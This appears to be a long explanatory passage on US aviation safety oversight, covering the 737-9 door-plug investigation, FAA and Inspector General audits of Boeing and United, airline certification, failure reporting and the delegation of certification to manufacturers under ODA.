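New door workers learned mainly by shadowing colleagues, without a list of tasks to master or a grading system. Of the five the NTSB interviewed, four had worked on 737 doors for less than two years and had never opened a plug. But all five had created removal records before, and Boeing had trained its 737 production staff in the procedure. Inexperience probably explains why nobody was ready to handle the plug properly, but it is a weaker explanation for the missing record.

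Boeing found 62 earlier occasions, involving 28 aircraft, on which workers had opened or removed plugs. They had created a removal record each time. But Boeing could count only documented openings, so these records are weak evidence that the procedure usually worked. The inspections of the rest of the fleet are more reassuring, although they show only that the bolts were in place, not that every worker had followed the procedure.

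### What FAA inspectors missed

The NTSB found that weak FAA oversight contributed to the accident. In the year to September 2023, the agency carried out 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations. None specifically mentioned the removal procedure, although inspectors knew that it had caused trouble for years. The FAA's rules also required staff to destroy most records of closed cases after five years, which made a long-running problem harder to see.

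The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General was already examining the same system. Congressional committees had asked for the review in 2021, more than two years before the blowout. For *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), its auditors examined three years of FAA audits and compliance cases, visited the 737 and 787 assembly lines, and interviewed FAA inspectors, Boeing and Spirit officials, and people who had made complaints. They concluded that the FAA's oversight was not effective and made 16 recommendations.

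The FAA had completed more than 300 audits in three years, when its policy required 54. But final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, so the inspectors could examine only a small share and had to choose those processes well.

The auditors found that inspectors often chose which processes to examine based on personal experience or what was going on that day. Inspectors rarely worked outside the first shift on weekdays, so they couldn't observe some tasks. Somebody closed the plug on the Alaska jet in the evening, outside those hours. The FAA's audit system recorded a process only if the inspector found a violation in it, so managers couldn't tell which processes nobody had examined.

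Inspectors also had to label each violation "isolated" or "systemic", which the FAA defined vaguely. Inspectors found 107 violations involving inspection and testing at the 737 factory and labeled only three systemic. One of those labeled isolated was a fault in work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft. The labels affected how the FAA followed up. In one audit, an inspector labeled five similar violations isolated, and the FAA did not ask Boeing to look for a root cause.

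Supplier control was also weak. A manufacturer or supplier is supposed to carry out a "first article inspection" when it starts making a part, measuring the part against the drawings to show that the production process works. If the part fails, the company changes the process and repeats the inspection until a part passes. The FAA did not require its inspectors to review the results.

The auditors asked for these results for seven sections of the 787 fuselage and found a completed inspection for only one. One supplier didn't carry out its first such inspection until its 534th section. The section with the completed inspection was also the only one without reported manufacturing errors. That comparison involves only seven sections, and a careful supplier might have made fewer errors with or without the inspection. The fact that neither Boeing nor the FAA knew the inspections were incomplete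 is more telling. By then, rework on the 787 had contributed to losses of more than $5.8 billion.

Boeing itself had disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 violations in the FAA's case system. This figure is hard to interpret. The FAA waives penalties for prompt disclosure, and it would be worrying if the company reported nothing. But it also means the FAA learned of most violations from the company it was regulating.

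The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the average number of problems per aircraft in final inspections of Boeing 737s rose by 0.091 a month between December 2020 and July 2023, or nearly three over the whole period. It was testing an FAA official's belief that the quality of Boeing's jets was steadily improving, and it used the official's own data. The data don't show an improvement, though the rise might only mean that inspectors became more thorough.

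The auditors also reviewed 34 reports that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees who carried out inspections for the FAA. The agency had closed 14, and had been considering the other 20 for more than 454 days on average.

The FAA accepted all 16 recommendations and set itself deadlines between March 2025 and March 2028. The last deadline is for training inspectors on its revised guidance and software.

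### The limit on monthly output

The FAA could have suspended Boeing's production certificate after the blowout. Instead, it took the milder step of barring the company from increasing 737 MAX production until quality improved. Aeronautics Magazine's *FAA Clears Boeing to Increase 737 MAX Production* gives the limit as 38 aircraft a month. Boeing had been building about 30 to 38 a month before the accident, so the limit mainly blocked its plans for growth.

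The limit applied to the company's whole 737 MAX output, regardless of the condition of any particular aircraft. Boeing had 90 days to produce a plan for fixing its quality problems, and senior FAA officials met the company weekly to review its progress. The FAA raised the limit to 42 a month in October 2025. In May 2026, Boeing completed the last major review it needed to reach 47 a month, according to the Lynnwood Times (2026). Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, has said it will eventually build 63 a month (AviationPros, *FAA approves Boeing’s next Max production increase, CEO Ortberg says*). Boeing plans to use the Everett line for rates above 47.

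There is a good argument for limiting output in this way, because it reduces the reward for rushing. Boeing's chief financial officer admitted after the blowout that for years the company had prioritized moving aircraft through the factory over "getting it done right". A limit also lets the FAA act on signs of poor quality across a factory without identifying a defect in each aircraft or grounding jets that are flying safely.

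But a production limit doesn't train workers to install parts correctly, and it makes airlines wait longer for new aircraft. The FAA also needs reliable measures of quality to decide when to relax the limit, and the Inspector General's findings give some reason to doubt that it had them in 2024. The reviews before each increase matter at least as much as the limit itself.

### Missing inspection records for the 787

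Gaps in production records can lead to inspections long after delivery. In November 2026, the FAA ordered inspections of sealant in the centre wing fuel tanks of certain 787s, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*. Boeing could not document that workers had done the required visual and adhesion checks during manufacture. If the sealant is defective, a lightning strike could ignite fuel vapour and cause an explosion.

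The FAA treated the lack of verification as an unsafe condition, even though the missing records don't prove that the sealant is faulty or even that nobody checked it. That seems reasonable given what a bad seal could do. The FAA's airworthiness directive, which takes effect on 7 December 2026, requires airlines to examine the sealant, test how well it sticks and repair it where necessary. It covers an estimated 60 US-registered aircraft.

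The FAA expects the inspection and tests to take about 34 hours of work and cost $2,890 per aircraft, or $173,400 for the US fleet. It didn't have enough data to estimate the cost of repairs. Boeing's warranty may cover some of the costs. The FAA has confirmed that Boeing is also carrying out the required checks on aircraft the directive doesn't cover.

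## How airlines are approved and aircraft in service are watched

After a manufacturer delivers an aircraft, the airline becomes primarily responsible for keeping it airworthy. The FAA assesses a new airline before it carries passengers, then monitors both the airline and the aircraft type for as long as they fly.

### Certifying a new airline

Suppose a start-up airline wants to fly the 180-seat jet. According to the FAA's *Introduction to Certification*, it must get through five phases, with three "gates" between them. In the first two, pre-application and formal application, the agency briefs the company and decides whether its documents are good enough to assess. In the third, called "design assessment", the agency assesses the design of the airline's procedures. In the fourth, inspectors watch the staff carry those procedures out. For example, inspectors might check in the third phase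 that the manual tells mechanics how to hand over an unfinished job, then watch a shift change in the fourth to see whether the mechanics follow it. The fifth phase is administrative and ends with the agency issuing the certificate and operations specifications.

The proving flights come near the end of the fourth phase. If no airline has flown the type before, part 121 requires at least 100 hours of proving flights. The FAA can reduce the total, but at least ten hours must be at night. An airline adding a type that others already fly normally needs 50 hours for each kind of operation. Airlines can't sell seats on proving flights, and inspectors may test the crew with problems such as a diversion to another airport.

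The FAA also checks the airline's managers. Under part 119, the director of operations must hold an airline transport pilot certificate and have three years' recent experience managing flight operations. The director of maintenance and the chief inspector must be certificated mechanics. The FAA can accept comparable experience instead. The airline must report a vacancy in any of the required posts within ten days (eCFR).

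The airline's manual sets out these managers' duties and the procedures that crews and mechanics follow. The airline's maintenance programme starts from a minimum set of scheduled tasks, which the manufacturer, airlines and regulators work out together before a new type enters service. The airline must also list the maintenance jobs that could endanger the aircraft if done badly. A second person must inspect each of these jobs, because part 121 bars mechanics from doing the required inspection of their own work.

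The certificate contains little more than the airline's name, main base and certificate number. The operations specifications contain the detail, including the aircraft and routes, the intervals between overhauls, the method of controlling weight and balance, whether the airline may carry hazardous materials, and any exemptions it has. The FAA can change them against the airline's wishes, so it can withdraw permission for one airport or aircraft type without closing the airline. It must normally allow at least seven days for the airline to object and another 30 before the change takes effect, but in an emergency the change applies on the day the airline receives notice.

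Airlines sometimes rent an aircraft with its crew, which is called a wet lease. Passengers may buy tickets from one company and be flown by another company's pilots. The FAA reads the contract and decides which company has operational control, based on who trains the crew, maintains the aircraft, dispatches the flights and sets the schedule. It then names that company in both airlines' operations specifications.

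### Pilots, broken equipment and repair shops

Several other approvals are specific to the aircraft an airline flies. Pilots earn a type rating by passing a test in the aircraft or an approved simulator, and then undergo regular training and checks.

When a manufacturer produces a new version of an aircraft, the Flight Standardization Board sets the extra training at one of five levels.

| Level | How pilots learn the differences |
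|---|---|
| A | They read a bulletin or revised manual pages |
| B | They take a course with slides, video or a computer |
| C | They practise with the systems in a training device |
| D | They practise manoeuvres in a more capable training device |
| E | They train in a full flight simulator or the aircraft, and normally need a new type rating |

The board can set suitable training only if it understands the differences. The 737 MAX entered service with level B training for pilots who already flew the previous 737, and that course did not cover the software involved in the two crashes.

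The FAA also decides which equipment can be broken when an aircraft takes off. Without special permission, everything installed would have to work, and an airline could have to cancel a flight because of a faulty reading light. For each aircraft type, a board of FAA specialists approves a master minimum equipment list, with advice from the manufacturer and airlines. Each airline writes its own version, which can be stricter but not more lenient. The list gives a deadline for each repair, often three or ten days, and any precautions for flying in the meantime.

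These lists must be consistent with the safety analysis behind the type certificate. In the earlier example, a jet with two independent sensors had a 1 in 10 billion chance per hour of losing both. If the jet took off with one already broken, the chance of losing the other would be 1 in 100,000 per hour, which is 10,000 times the limit. With a third independent sensor, the jet could take off with one broken and still have only a 1 in 10 billion chance per hour of losing the remaining two. An airline that wants to keep flying with faults may therefore need a design with more backups than the certification rules alone require.

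Airlines contract out much of their repair work to repair stations, which hold their own FAA certificates with ratings for the kinds of work they can do. The airline remains responsible for the result, so both it and the FAA have to check the contractor.

### Reports of failures

US regulators have collected reports of mechanical failures since the 1930s. An early rule required operators to report any failure that endangered an aircraft or could have. After complaints that the rule was ambiguous, the government added a list of specific events to report but kept the general duty, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety (AVS) Service Difficulty Reporting System* (2024).

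The current rule for airlines works the same way. The FAA's *Service difficulty reports* lists the failures that airlines must report, starting with fires in flight and false fire warnings. Airlines must also report any other failure that they believe has endangered an aircraft or may do so. They have 96 hours to report, according to *FAA Issues InFO on Service Difficulty Reports*, a notice from ARSA, a repair-station trade association. Repair stations have had to report serious defects since a 2001 rule.

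Manufacturers have a separate list of failures they must report, which includes the complete loss of more than one hydraulic system on a single flight. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) exempts failures that the manufacturer decides were due to improper maintenance. This keeps airlines' mistakes out of a system meant to find faulty products, but it can also hide a mistake that several airlines are making.

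That happened before the worst air accident in US history. In May 1979, an engine and the pylon attaching it to the wing tore off an American Airlines DC-10 during take-off from Chicago. The crash killed 273 people. American's mechanics had cracked the pylon eight weeks earlier while using a forklift to handle the engine and pylon as one unit. Continental Airlines had damaged two DC-10s in a similar way during the previous six months. It repaired them and told the manufacturer, but neither Continental nor the manufacturer reported the damage to the FAA, because they regarded it as a maintenance error.

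Reports are of little use unless someone analyses them. The FAA cancelled its internal instructions for handling them in 2011 and didn't issue new ones until March 2024. The FAA acknowledged that by then its management of the data had become "very inconsistent".

### Protecting people who report mistakes

Compulsory reports mostly concern equipment. To learn about human errors, the FAA needs people to describe their own mistakes, which they are unlikely to do if they might lose their licences for it.

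In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. The FAA set one up in 1975, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA, which has no power over their licences, took over the system the following year.

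NASA removes names before sharing reports. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or anyone the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which a committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews each report. The committee can recommend retraining instead of punishment. Reports from both programmes are useful for finding hazards that nobody had thought of, but much less useful for measuring how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report.

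Companies can get similar leniency by disclosing their own violations, but the regulator has to enforce the conditions for it. An internal FAA investigation found that the office overseeing Southwest Airlines had wrongly accepted several events into a voluntary disclosure programme. The agency had also let Southwest fly 88 aircraft while knowing that the airline had not properly completed required inspections.

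### Accident investigation

The NTSB investigates accidents independently of the FAA, whose own decisions may have contributed to them. The NTSB was part of the Department of Transportation until Congress made it fully separate in the mid-1970s. It can only recommend changes, but the department has to respond to each recommendation within 90 days.

Investigators rely on technical help from the manufacturer, airline and unions, which can join an investigation as "parties" and supply specialists, but not lawyers or insurers. The NTSB writes the analysis and conclusions itself, and US law bars people from using its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The party system gives investigators access to the people who know the aircraft best, but those people work for organisations with a stake in the findings.

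If an American-built airliner crashes abroad, the country where it crashed normally leads the investigation. The NTSB can take part because the United States approved the design.

### Airworthiness directives and grounding

The FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition that probably exists, or could develop, in other aircraft of the same design. The directive specifies what operators must do and sets a deadline, often in flights or flight hours. An airline can propose another method that offers an acceptable level of safety. The FAA usually invites public comment before issuing a directive, but can skip that step if the danger is urgent.

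A directive can require as little as a new page in the flight manual, which was the FAA's initial response to the first 737 MAX crash, or it can ground the fleet. In January 2013, after batteries overheated on two Boeing 787s and one caught fire, the FAA prohibited US airlines from flying the type until they had made the batteries safe. It used a directive again for the 737-9 door plugs in 2024.

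The agency has other ways to ground a type. It stopped 737 MAX flights in March 2019 with an emergency order, which also kept foreign-registered MAXs out of US airspace. After the 1979 DC-10 crash, it suspended the aircraft's type certificate for more than five weeks, although maintenance had caused the initial damage. The NTSB also criticised the design, because the loss of the engine had disabled warnings that might have helped the crew. Regulators often have to ground a type before they know whether its design, the factory or an airline is at fault.

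Grounding a whole fleet is very expensive, which gives a regulator reason to wait for better evidence, but the aircraft keep carrying passengers in the meantime. Reports on aircraft in service are most valuable when they reveal a problem early enough that an inspection or a cheap repair can deal with it.

### Safety management systems

Congress told the FAA in 2010 to require safety management systems at airlines, and the agency issued the rule in 2015. In 2020, after the MAX crashes, Congress extended the requirement to manufacturers that hold both a type certificate and a production certificate for the same product. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) put that extension into effect and also applied the requirement to charter and air tour operators.

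A safety management system (SMS) has four parts: a safety policy, a process for assessing and controlling risks, checks that the controls work, and training and communication. One executive controls the money and staff and has final responsibility. Employees must be able to report hazards confidentially without fear of reprisal, and manufacturers covered by the 2020 law must send the FAA a summary of those reports every six months.

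Under the eCFR's *Part 5—Safety Management Systems*, airlines had until 28 May 2025 to update their existing systems. Established manufacturers had to submit a plan by 28 November 2024 and must put it into effect by 28 May 2027. Existing charter and air tour operators have the same 2027 deadline.

The 2024 rule also requires a company that finds a hazard to tell others who could help to fix it. In the FAA's example, an airline's pilots notice small, repeated problems with the flight controls, none of which would look alarming alone, and the airline tells the manufacturer. The manufacturer traces the problems to a badly calibrated tool on an assembly line, works out which other aircraft the tool may have affected, and sends instructions to their operators.

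The evidence that safety management systems (SMS) prevent accidents is fairly weak. The FAA described the support from its voluntary programme as "anecdotal" and did not quantify the benefits. It estimated the cost at $47.4 million a year, excluding the cost of fixing any hazards that companies find. The agency did identify 35 charter accidents between 2015 and 2019 that caused deaths or serious injuries and that an SMS could have mitigated, but it made that judgement with hindsight. An SMS also depends on managers acting on its findings, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they do.

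### The 2026 audit of the FAA's work at United

In early 2024, United Airlines had a series of incidents, including one in which a wheel fell off a Boeing 777 during take-off and another in which a 737 rolled off a runway in Houston. The FAA increased its oversight and restricted United's growth. In October 2024, it ended the restrictions after a special review found no significant safety issues.

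The Department of Transportation's Inspector General, who had also criticised the FAA's inspections at Boeing, audited the agency's supervision of United's maintenance between May 2024 and December 2025. The report of 18 February 2026 concluded that the FAA office responsible for United had too few inspectors to oversee safety risks. Behm told Congress in March that a third of the office's posts were vacant (*Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, 2026). *FAA Slammed in New Report That Found it Relied Upon ‘Virtual’ Inspections* (Paddle Your Own Kanoo, 2026) dates that figure to July 2025.

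The office's inspectors were unevenly spread. Four covered about 521 Boeing 737s, or about 130 aircraft per inspector, while three covered 53 Boeing 767s, or about 18 per inspector (Shepardson, 2026). The number assigned to the 737 complied with the FAA's staffing rules, which suggests that the rules were part of the problem. According to Broderick, in *Audit Flags Nagging FAA Maintenance Oversight Issues*, two inspectors oversaw an operation that handled more than 2,000 engines, and one was due to retire in 2026.

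United relied on 22 outside repair stations for essential maintenance. The FAA failed to complete the required inspections at eight of them in fiscal year 2023 and 13 in 2024, according to AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA's Oversight of United's Maintenance Practices*.

FAA policy was to postpone an on-site inspection if the office lacked the staff or travel money for it, but inspectors told the auditors that their managers had instructed them to do the work remotely instead (Yamat, 2026, in *After United flights roll off tarmac, lose tires, audit finds FAA isn’t*). In 2024, the office did about 40% of its inspections of United's maintenance facilities virtually. The auditors reviewed 33 reports of virtual inspections, and in nearly half of them the inspector had marked at least 50% of the questions "not observable". That answer was meant for cases such as a question about de-icing in summer.

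The FAA said it chose virtual inspections to keep up surveillance despite limited resources. A partial inspection may well be better than none, but recording it as complete hides what inspectors didn't check. The agency also uses inspection results in models that help it decide where to send inspectors next, and Behm warned that these models don't account for the extra uncertainty of a virtual inspection. A facility that nobody has properly examined could therefore look safer than it is.

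Inspectors also had trouble seeing United's SMS data. They told the auditors that the airline would show them parts of its records in a video meeting, or let them read the records at its offices under supervision, but would not let them take copies or screenshots. Airlines worry that the public could get safety records from the FAA under freedom of information law. The rules allow companies to mark SMS data as confidential, but the auditors found that the FAA had not taught its inspectors enough about these protections or how to request the data.

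The auditors were assessing the FAA, not United, and none of this proves that the airline's maintenance was unsafe. But the result of the FAA's 2024 review is less reassuring when its routine inspections left so many questions unanswered. The problem also extends beyond one FAA office. The audit was the fifth in a series on different airlines, and a July 2025 report on SkyWest found that turnover among FAA managers had delayed the resolution of maintenance violations there.

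The Inspector General made six recommendations, including basing inspector numbers on the size of an airline's fleet. The FAA accepted five in full and one in part, and promised to act on them by 31 December 2026.

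## How manufacturers' employees certify on the regulator's behalf

The FAA relies on delegates for much of its certification work. The United States Code's *Issuance of certificates* lets it appoint a qualified private person or an employee whom that person supervises. Anyone affected by a delegate's decision can ask the FAA to reconsider it, and the agency must change or reverse the decision if it finds it unreasonable or unwarranted.

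### Individual designees

The US government has used private individuals to examine, test and inspect aircraft since at least 1927, according to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). In the 1940s, the FAA's predecessor set up several programmes for individual designees. Designated engineering representatives approve technical data in areas such as structures, engines and fuel systems. Other designees inspect manufactured products or give pilots their tests.

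Some engineering representatives are independent consultants, while others work for the company whose design they are reviewing. The FAA appoints and supervises each one directly. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (2011), the agency can examine all the evidence behind a representative's approval, check a few calculations, or accept the representative's report at face value. FAA engineers who worked with the same representatives for years could learn whose reports needed a closer look.

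The FAA also began delegating to whole organisations. In 1956 it let approved manufacturers of small aeroplanes, engines and propellers carry out certification work on their own products. A 1965 programme allowed repair stations, airlines and manufacturers to issue supplemental type certificates, and a 1978 rule let airlines and repair stations develop data for major repairs without the FAA's approval. By May 2004 there were 135 delegated organisations under four programmes, and 4,333 individual designees in engineering and manufacturing. The FAA still approved each person a delegated organisation chose to do the delegated work.

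### What changed in 2005

The FAA merged the four programmes into Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), and existing organisations had to switch by November 2009. ODA was open to more kinds of company and covered more kinds of work. The FAA also began approving a company's process for selecting unit members, and after about two years the company could choose them without the agency's agreement. Under the 2005 rule, unit members "are not considered appointed by the FAA".

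Thirty-six people and organisations commented on the proposal. Eleven supported it in general terms and 14 opposed it, including United Airlines and two unions that represent FAA staff. Some opponents wanted the agency to hire more inspectors instead. The FAA replied that ODA mainly reorganised existing delegations and took no money away from hiring. Another commenter predicted that supervising a company's systems would weaken the FAA's grasp of technical detail and eventually reduce safety. The agency expected safety to improve because its staff would have more time for the most critical tasks.

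Boeing, Piper and the Aerospace Industries Association objected that the FAA would still review individual unit members. They argued that if the agency trusted a company's system, it should let the company use that system to choose the people. The FAA agreed that experienced companies might eventually do this, but only once they had shown that they could select qualified people.

The 2011 audit suggests that the FAA gave up this control too easily. One manufacturer promoted an engineer to a management post in its ODA even though the FAA had recorded "a consistent lack of integrity" on his part and advised against ever appointing him to act for the agency. Only three of the five FAA offices the auditors visited checked candidates against the agency's database of past performance. In October 2021 the FAA resumed approving unit members and began assigning them advisers (FAA, 2022).

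### Setting up a unit

If the maker of the 180-seat jet wants its own ODA, the eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* (14 CFR part 183, subpart D) requires it to have suitable facilities and staff, and experience of both the work and FAA procedures. The organisation itself must have that experience, so a start-up full of veteran engineers would not qualify. The FAA must also decide that it needs someone to do the work on its behalf.

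The company then writes a procedures manual, which the FAA must approve before it grants the authorisation. The manual lists the only functions the unit may perform and explains how and where its members will do the work. It also covers training, the knowledge required for each post, the method of appointing members, and the company's audits of the unit. If the unit ignores the manual, the FAA can seek a civil penalty. Under the older programmes, most breaches of a company's manual did not violate the regulations.

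The unit needs an administrator and enough engineers, test pilots or inspectors for its functions. The company must give them sufficient authority and ensure that neither their other duties nor their managers interfere with their work for the FAA. US law treats unit members as independent of their employer while they perform that work, but the employer still pays them and decides whether to promote them.

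The company has 48 hours to tell the FAA about any change that could stop it from meeting the rules. If the company loses key staff or moves the unit, the unit's members must stop any function the change might affect until the FAA approves the new arrangement.

### How a unit member makes a finding

In one test, engineers drop the jet's landing gear to see whether it can absorb a hard landing. One of the manufacturer's engineers then writes a report arguing that the result shows compliance with a particular rule. If the FAA has delegated the finding, a unit member, who may work down the corridor from the author, reads the report and decides whether the argument is good enough. The unit member's approval has the same effect as an FAA engineer's, unless the agency reconsiders it.

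The company must keep the data and the record of the unit member's decision for as long as it has the ODA. FAA staff can inspect them at any time and for any reason.

The FAA keeps some findings, called retained items, for itself. On this jet, it might retain findings about a new kind of electronic flight control and delegate findings about the strength of the seats. A unit member may not issue a certificate until the FAA has made every finding it retained. Since 2020, the law has also barred the FAA from delegating non-routine findings on an airliner's most critical systems until it has validated the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour.

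To divide the work sensibly, the FAA has to recognise early which parts of the design are novel or dangerous, and it relies heavily on the company's certification plan to do so. The Inspector General's auditors looked at FAA audits from 2005 to 2008, when companies still worked under the older programmes, and found 45 cases suggesting that the agency had not reviewed a plan carefully. One manufacturer's plan did not show how the aircraft would comply with certain flight control rules. Another company had no evidence that anyone had performed critical tests on a new engine component.

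A more serious example is the Boeing 787, which the FAA grounded in 2013 because of its batteries. Boeing's designees had overseen the battery tests. According to AVweb's *FAA Doesn't Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*, the NTSB later criticised the FAA for inadequate guidance and oversight, which had led to the omission of a critical safety test. Even a unit member who judges test reports well can miss a danger that nobody thought to test for.

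The unit's duties continue after the aircraft enters service. The company must monitor reported problems with anything its unit approved and tell the FAA about any condition that could be unsafe or any product that turns out not to comply. If the FAA orders an investigation, the company carries it out and reports the results.

### How the FAA supervises a unit

An FAA group called an Organization Management Team oversees each ODA holder. The team used to work through an 18-item checklist every year and carry out a larger audit every two years. In October 2025, the FAA issued Order 8100.15C, *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), which replaced this schedule with surveillance based on risk.

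The FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025) explains the new method. The agency gives each company a surveillance period of one to four years, depending on the company's performance and the complexity of its authorisation. The team spreads its checks over that period and covers eight parts of the company's system, such as training, records and the selection of unit members. To decide how many checks each delegated function needs, the FAA multiplies the severity of a possible mistake by its likelihood. It estimates the likelihood from the number of the company's unfinished corrective actions, giving extra weight to systemic problems.

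This should direct inspectors to known problems, which is better than treating every company alike. But the number of unfinished corrective actions depends on how many faults somebody has already found. A company whose faults have gone unnoticed could receive fewer checks than one that audits itself thoroughly.

The FAA introduced an earlier risk-scoring tool in 2007 to help engineers choose which certification projects to review. Engineers complained that it tended to rate projects as low risk even when they had entered warning signs, such as a company's lack of experience with the design. The FAA withdrew it for revision in 2009. The agency has promised to monitor the new method and can adjust the scoring without rewriting the order.

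An ODA lasts until the date on the FAA's letter of designation, and the company cannot transfer it. The company must also keep its manual up to date. The FAA may suspend its authorisation if, within 12 months of the 2025 order taking effect, the company has not submitted a version that reflects the order.

The FAA can take back one of an ODA's functions and leave the rest, as it did with airworthiness certificates for new Boeing jets.

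### How much work companies do

There were 84 ODAs in November 2010 and about 80 in 2015. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Webinar* (2025) lists 74 active holders and one under suspension as of 18 July 2025. Holders include airlines, repair businesses and makers of engines and electronics as well as aircraft manufacturers. The FAA also still uses individual designees. It had 3,655 of them in engineering and manufacturing in 2010, and many more designees give pilots their tests or carry out medical examinations.

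The commonly cited figure of 90% for companies' share of certification work refers to different things in different reports. In 2011, the Inspector General reported that designees at one manufacturer had made about 90% of the compliance findings for one new design. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015) reports that one manufacturer approved about 90% of the design decisions for all its own aircraft. According to AVweb, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, puts the share at more than 90% for new aircraft and parts in general.

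These figures are all high enough to show that US certification could not continue in its present form without delegates. They are less useful for judging whether the FAA has delegated too much, because a count of findings gives a seat cushion the same weight as a flight-control computer. An agency that kept only 10% of findings for itself might still be examining most of the dangerous items.

### The case for delegation

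The engineers who designed a system usually understand it better than anyone at the FAA, and their colleagues in the ODA unit have access to the same data, test rigs and specialists. A government agency would struggle to match that knowledge for every manufacturer. In 2015 the FAA employed about 700 engineers and 250 inspectors in its certification offices to oversee more than 1,600 manufacturers.

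The FAA's workload had also grown. The 2005 rule cites a GAO estimate that certification work had increased fivefold in 50 years. Steve Wallace, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, argued in 2019 that the agency could not afford to do every test itself and that designees worked "extremely well" for the most part.

Delegation can also save time. If the FAA has a long queue, an applicant may prefer to pay an ODA holder, although it can still ask the FAA to do the work. For the same reason, the FAA added a new kind of ODA in 2025 for testing pilots and mechanics. Training schools complained that a shortage of mechanic examiners was delaying their graduates, according to the Federal Register (2025). Some commenters thought the change would make flying less safe, but the FAA replied that they had not provided enough data.

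Data that would settle the matter are hard to find. The FAA wrote in 2005 that delegated organisations' approvals were as good as its own, but it was assessing a system it ran and depended on. AVweb's *GAO Criticizes FAA Designee Program* describes a more independent review of the FAA's 13,400 designees of all kinds. The GAO found that the FAA monitored them inconsistently, but found no systematic safety problem. Airliner crashes are also too rare for a comparison of accident rates to reveal much about the quality of individual findings.

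Supporters' other main argument is that delegation frees the FAA to concentrate on new and serious risks. The 2015 audit gives good reason to doubt that this was happening. The auditors reviewed the FAA's two-yearly audits of five ODA holders and found that about half of the 123 recorded problems were minor, mostly paperwork errors. One company had used its marketing name on a technical document. In another case, the FAA and a company took more than a year to deal with informal notes left in a project file.

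Meanwhile, inspectors were missing more important work. On the six oversight teams the auditors examined, 44% of staff did not complete the minimum number of inspections in fiscal year 2014, partly because they misunderstood the requirement. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people who did manufacturing work for the FAA but reviewed only nine. The auditors' statistician thought a proper sample would have been almost 60. Across the programme, the FAA checked only 4% of the people who certified work on its behalf at suppliers.

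None of this shows that the FAA would have done better without delegation, since the same staff would have had far more work. But the agency may not make good use of the time that companies' unit members save it.

### The case against delegation

The most obvious objection is that a unit member depends on the applicant for pay and promotion. When a judgement is difficult, even an honest engineer may lean towards the answer that keeps the project on schedule, especially if friends or future managers are waiting for the decision.

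In 2011 the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General described a unit member who had approved an aircraft as complying with fuel system rules. FAA engineers believed he had ignored wording that showed the aircraft did not comply, and they wanted the company to remove him. The company disagreed and took nearly a year to suspend his authority, during which he continued to approve certification data for the FAA. The FAA removed him permanently only after the Inspector General's auditors visited.

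Unit members who side with the FAA may face retaliation from their employer. SPEEA (2024), the union for Boeing's engineers, filed a complaint in April 2024 about the treatment of two unit members who had insisted in 2022 on different assumptions for an analysis of the computer networks on the 777 and 787. The FAA eventually supported them, and Boeing had to redo the work. Both then received identical negative performance reviews. According to The Columbian's *Boeing retaliated against its own engineers working for FAA, union says*, the union claimed that their manager had admitted marking them down at the request of the managers who had to resubmit the analysis. Slashdot noted that Boeing denied the accusation and said its investigators had found no evidence of retaliation or interference.

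If the union's account is right, the process reached the correct technical answer, but the engineers responsible for it were punished. The next engineer in the same position might keep quiet, and the FAA would never learn that there was anything to dispute.

Defenders of delegation point out that manufacturers have strong reasons of their own to avoid accidents, and that the rules forbid interference with unit members. But a manager under pressure to deliver this year may discount an accident that might happen in ten years, and interference can be as subtle as a disappointing pay rise. The FAA now approves unit members and gives them advisers, which helps because they have someone outside the company to call, but the FAA still does not set their salaries.

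A second objection is that delegation may weaken the FAA's own skills. Its engineers learn by examining designs, and they get less practice if companies do most of the examining. They may then find it harder to judge which findings the FAA should keep for itself. But an engineer who spends less time on routine seat tests could gain more experience of difficult systems. The evidence for a loss of technical skill is mostly anecdotal. The 2011 audit did find that many FAA engineers were unprepared for their new duties as supervisors, and one didn't realise he had any responsibility for enforcing the rules.

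Critics also worry that the list of items the FAA retains will keep shrinking. A joint government and industry committee recommended in 2012 that the FAA use ODA more fully. In October 2018, three weeks before the first 737 MAX crash, Congress allowed manufacturers to ask the FAA to lift limits on which low- and medium-risk items their unit members could certify. Each extension can look reasonable by itself, especially when the agency is short of staff and the company has performed well.

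The trend has been mixed, however. The FAA reported in a presentation that it retained more work in 2024 and became more involved in companies' projects. In the same year, its ratings of ODA holders' performance fell, and it recorded more cases of them failing to comply with airworthiness rules. A change in the rating scale may explain some of the fall, and staff who look more closely usually find more faults. The presentation also included a slide headed "Expanding Delegation" that listed safety analysis and human factors, two areas central to the 737 MAX case.

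### The 2012 investigation of FAA managers

The FAA's power to overrule or remove unit members protects the public only if its managers are willing to use it. In 2012, the Inspector General found that some managers had failed to support staff who tried to use this power at Boeing. The findings drew wider attention after the second 737 MAX crash, when *Investigation Found FAA Employees Warned of Boeing Influence Over Safety Approvals* (Robison, 2019) described a memo that the government had released under a public records request.

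The investigation followed complaints from FAA employees, some sent by anonymous fax. Investigators interviewed staff in the Transport Airplane Directorate, the part of the agency responsible for airliner designs. Their memo of 22 June 2012 concluded that managers there and at headquarters had "not always supported" employees' efforts to hold Boeing accountable, and that this had created a negative atmosphere.

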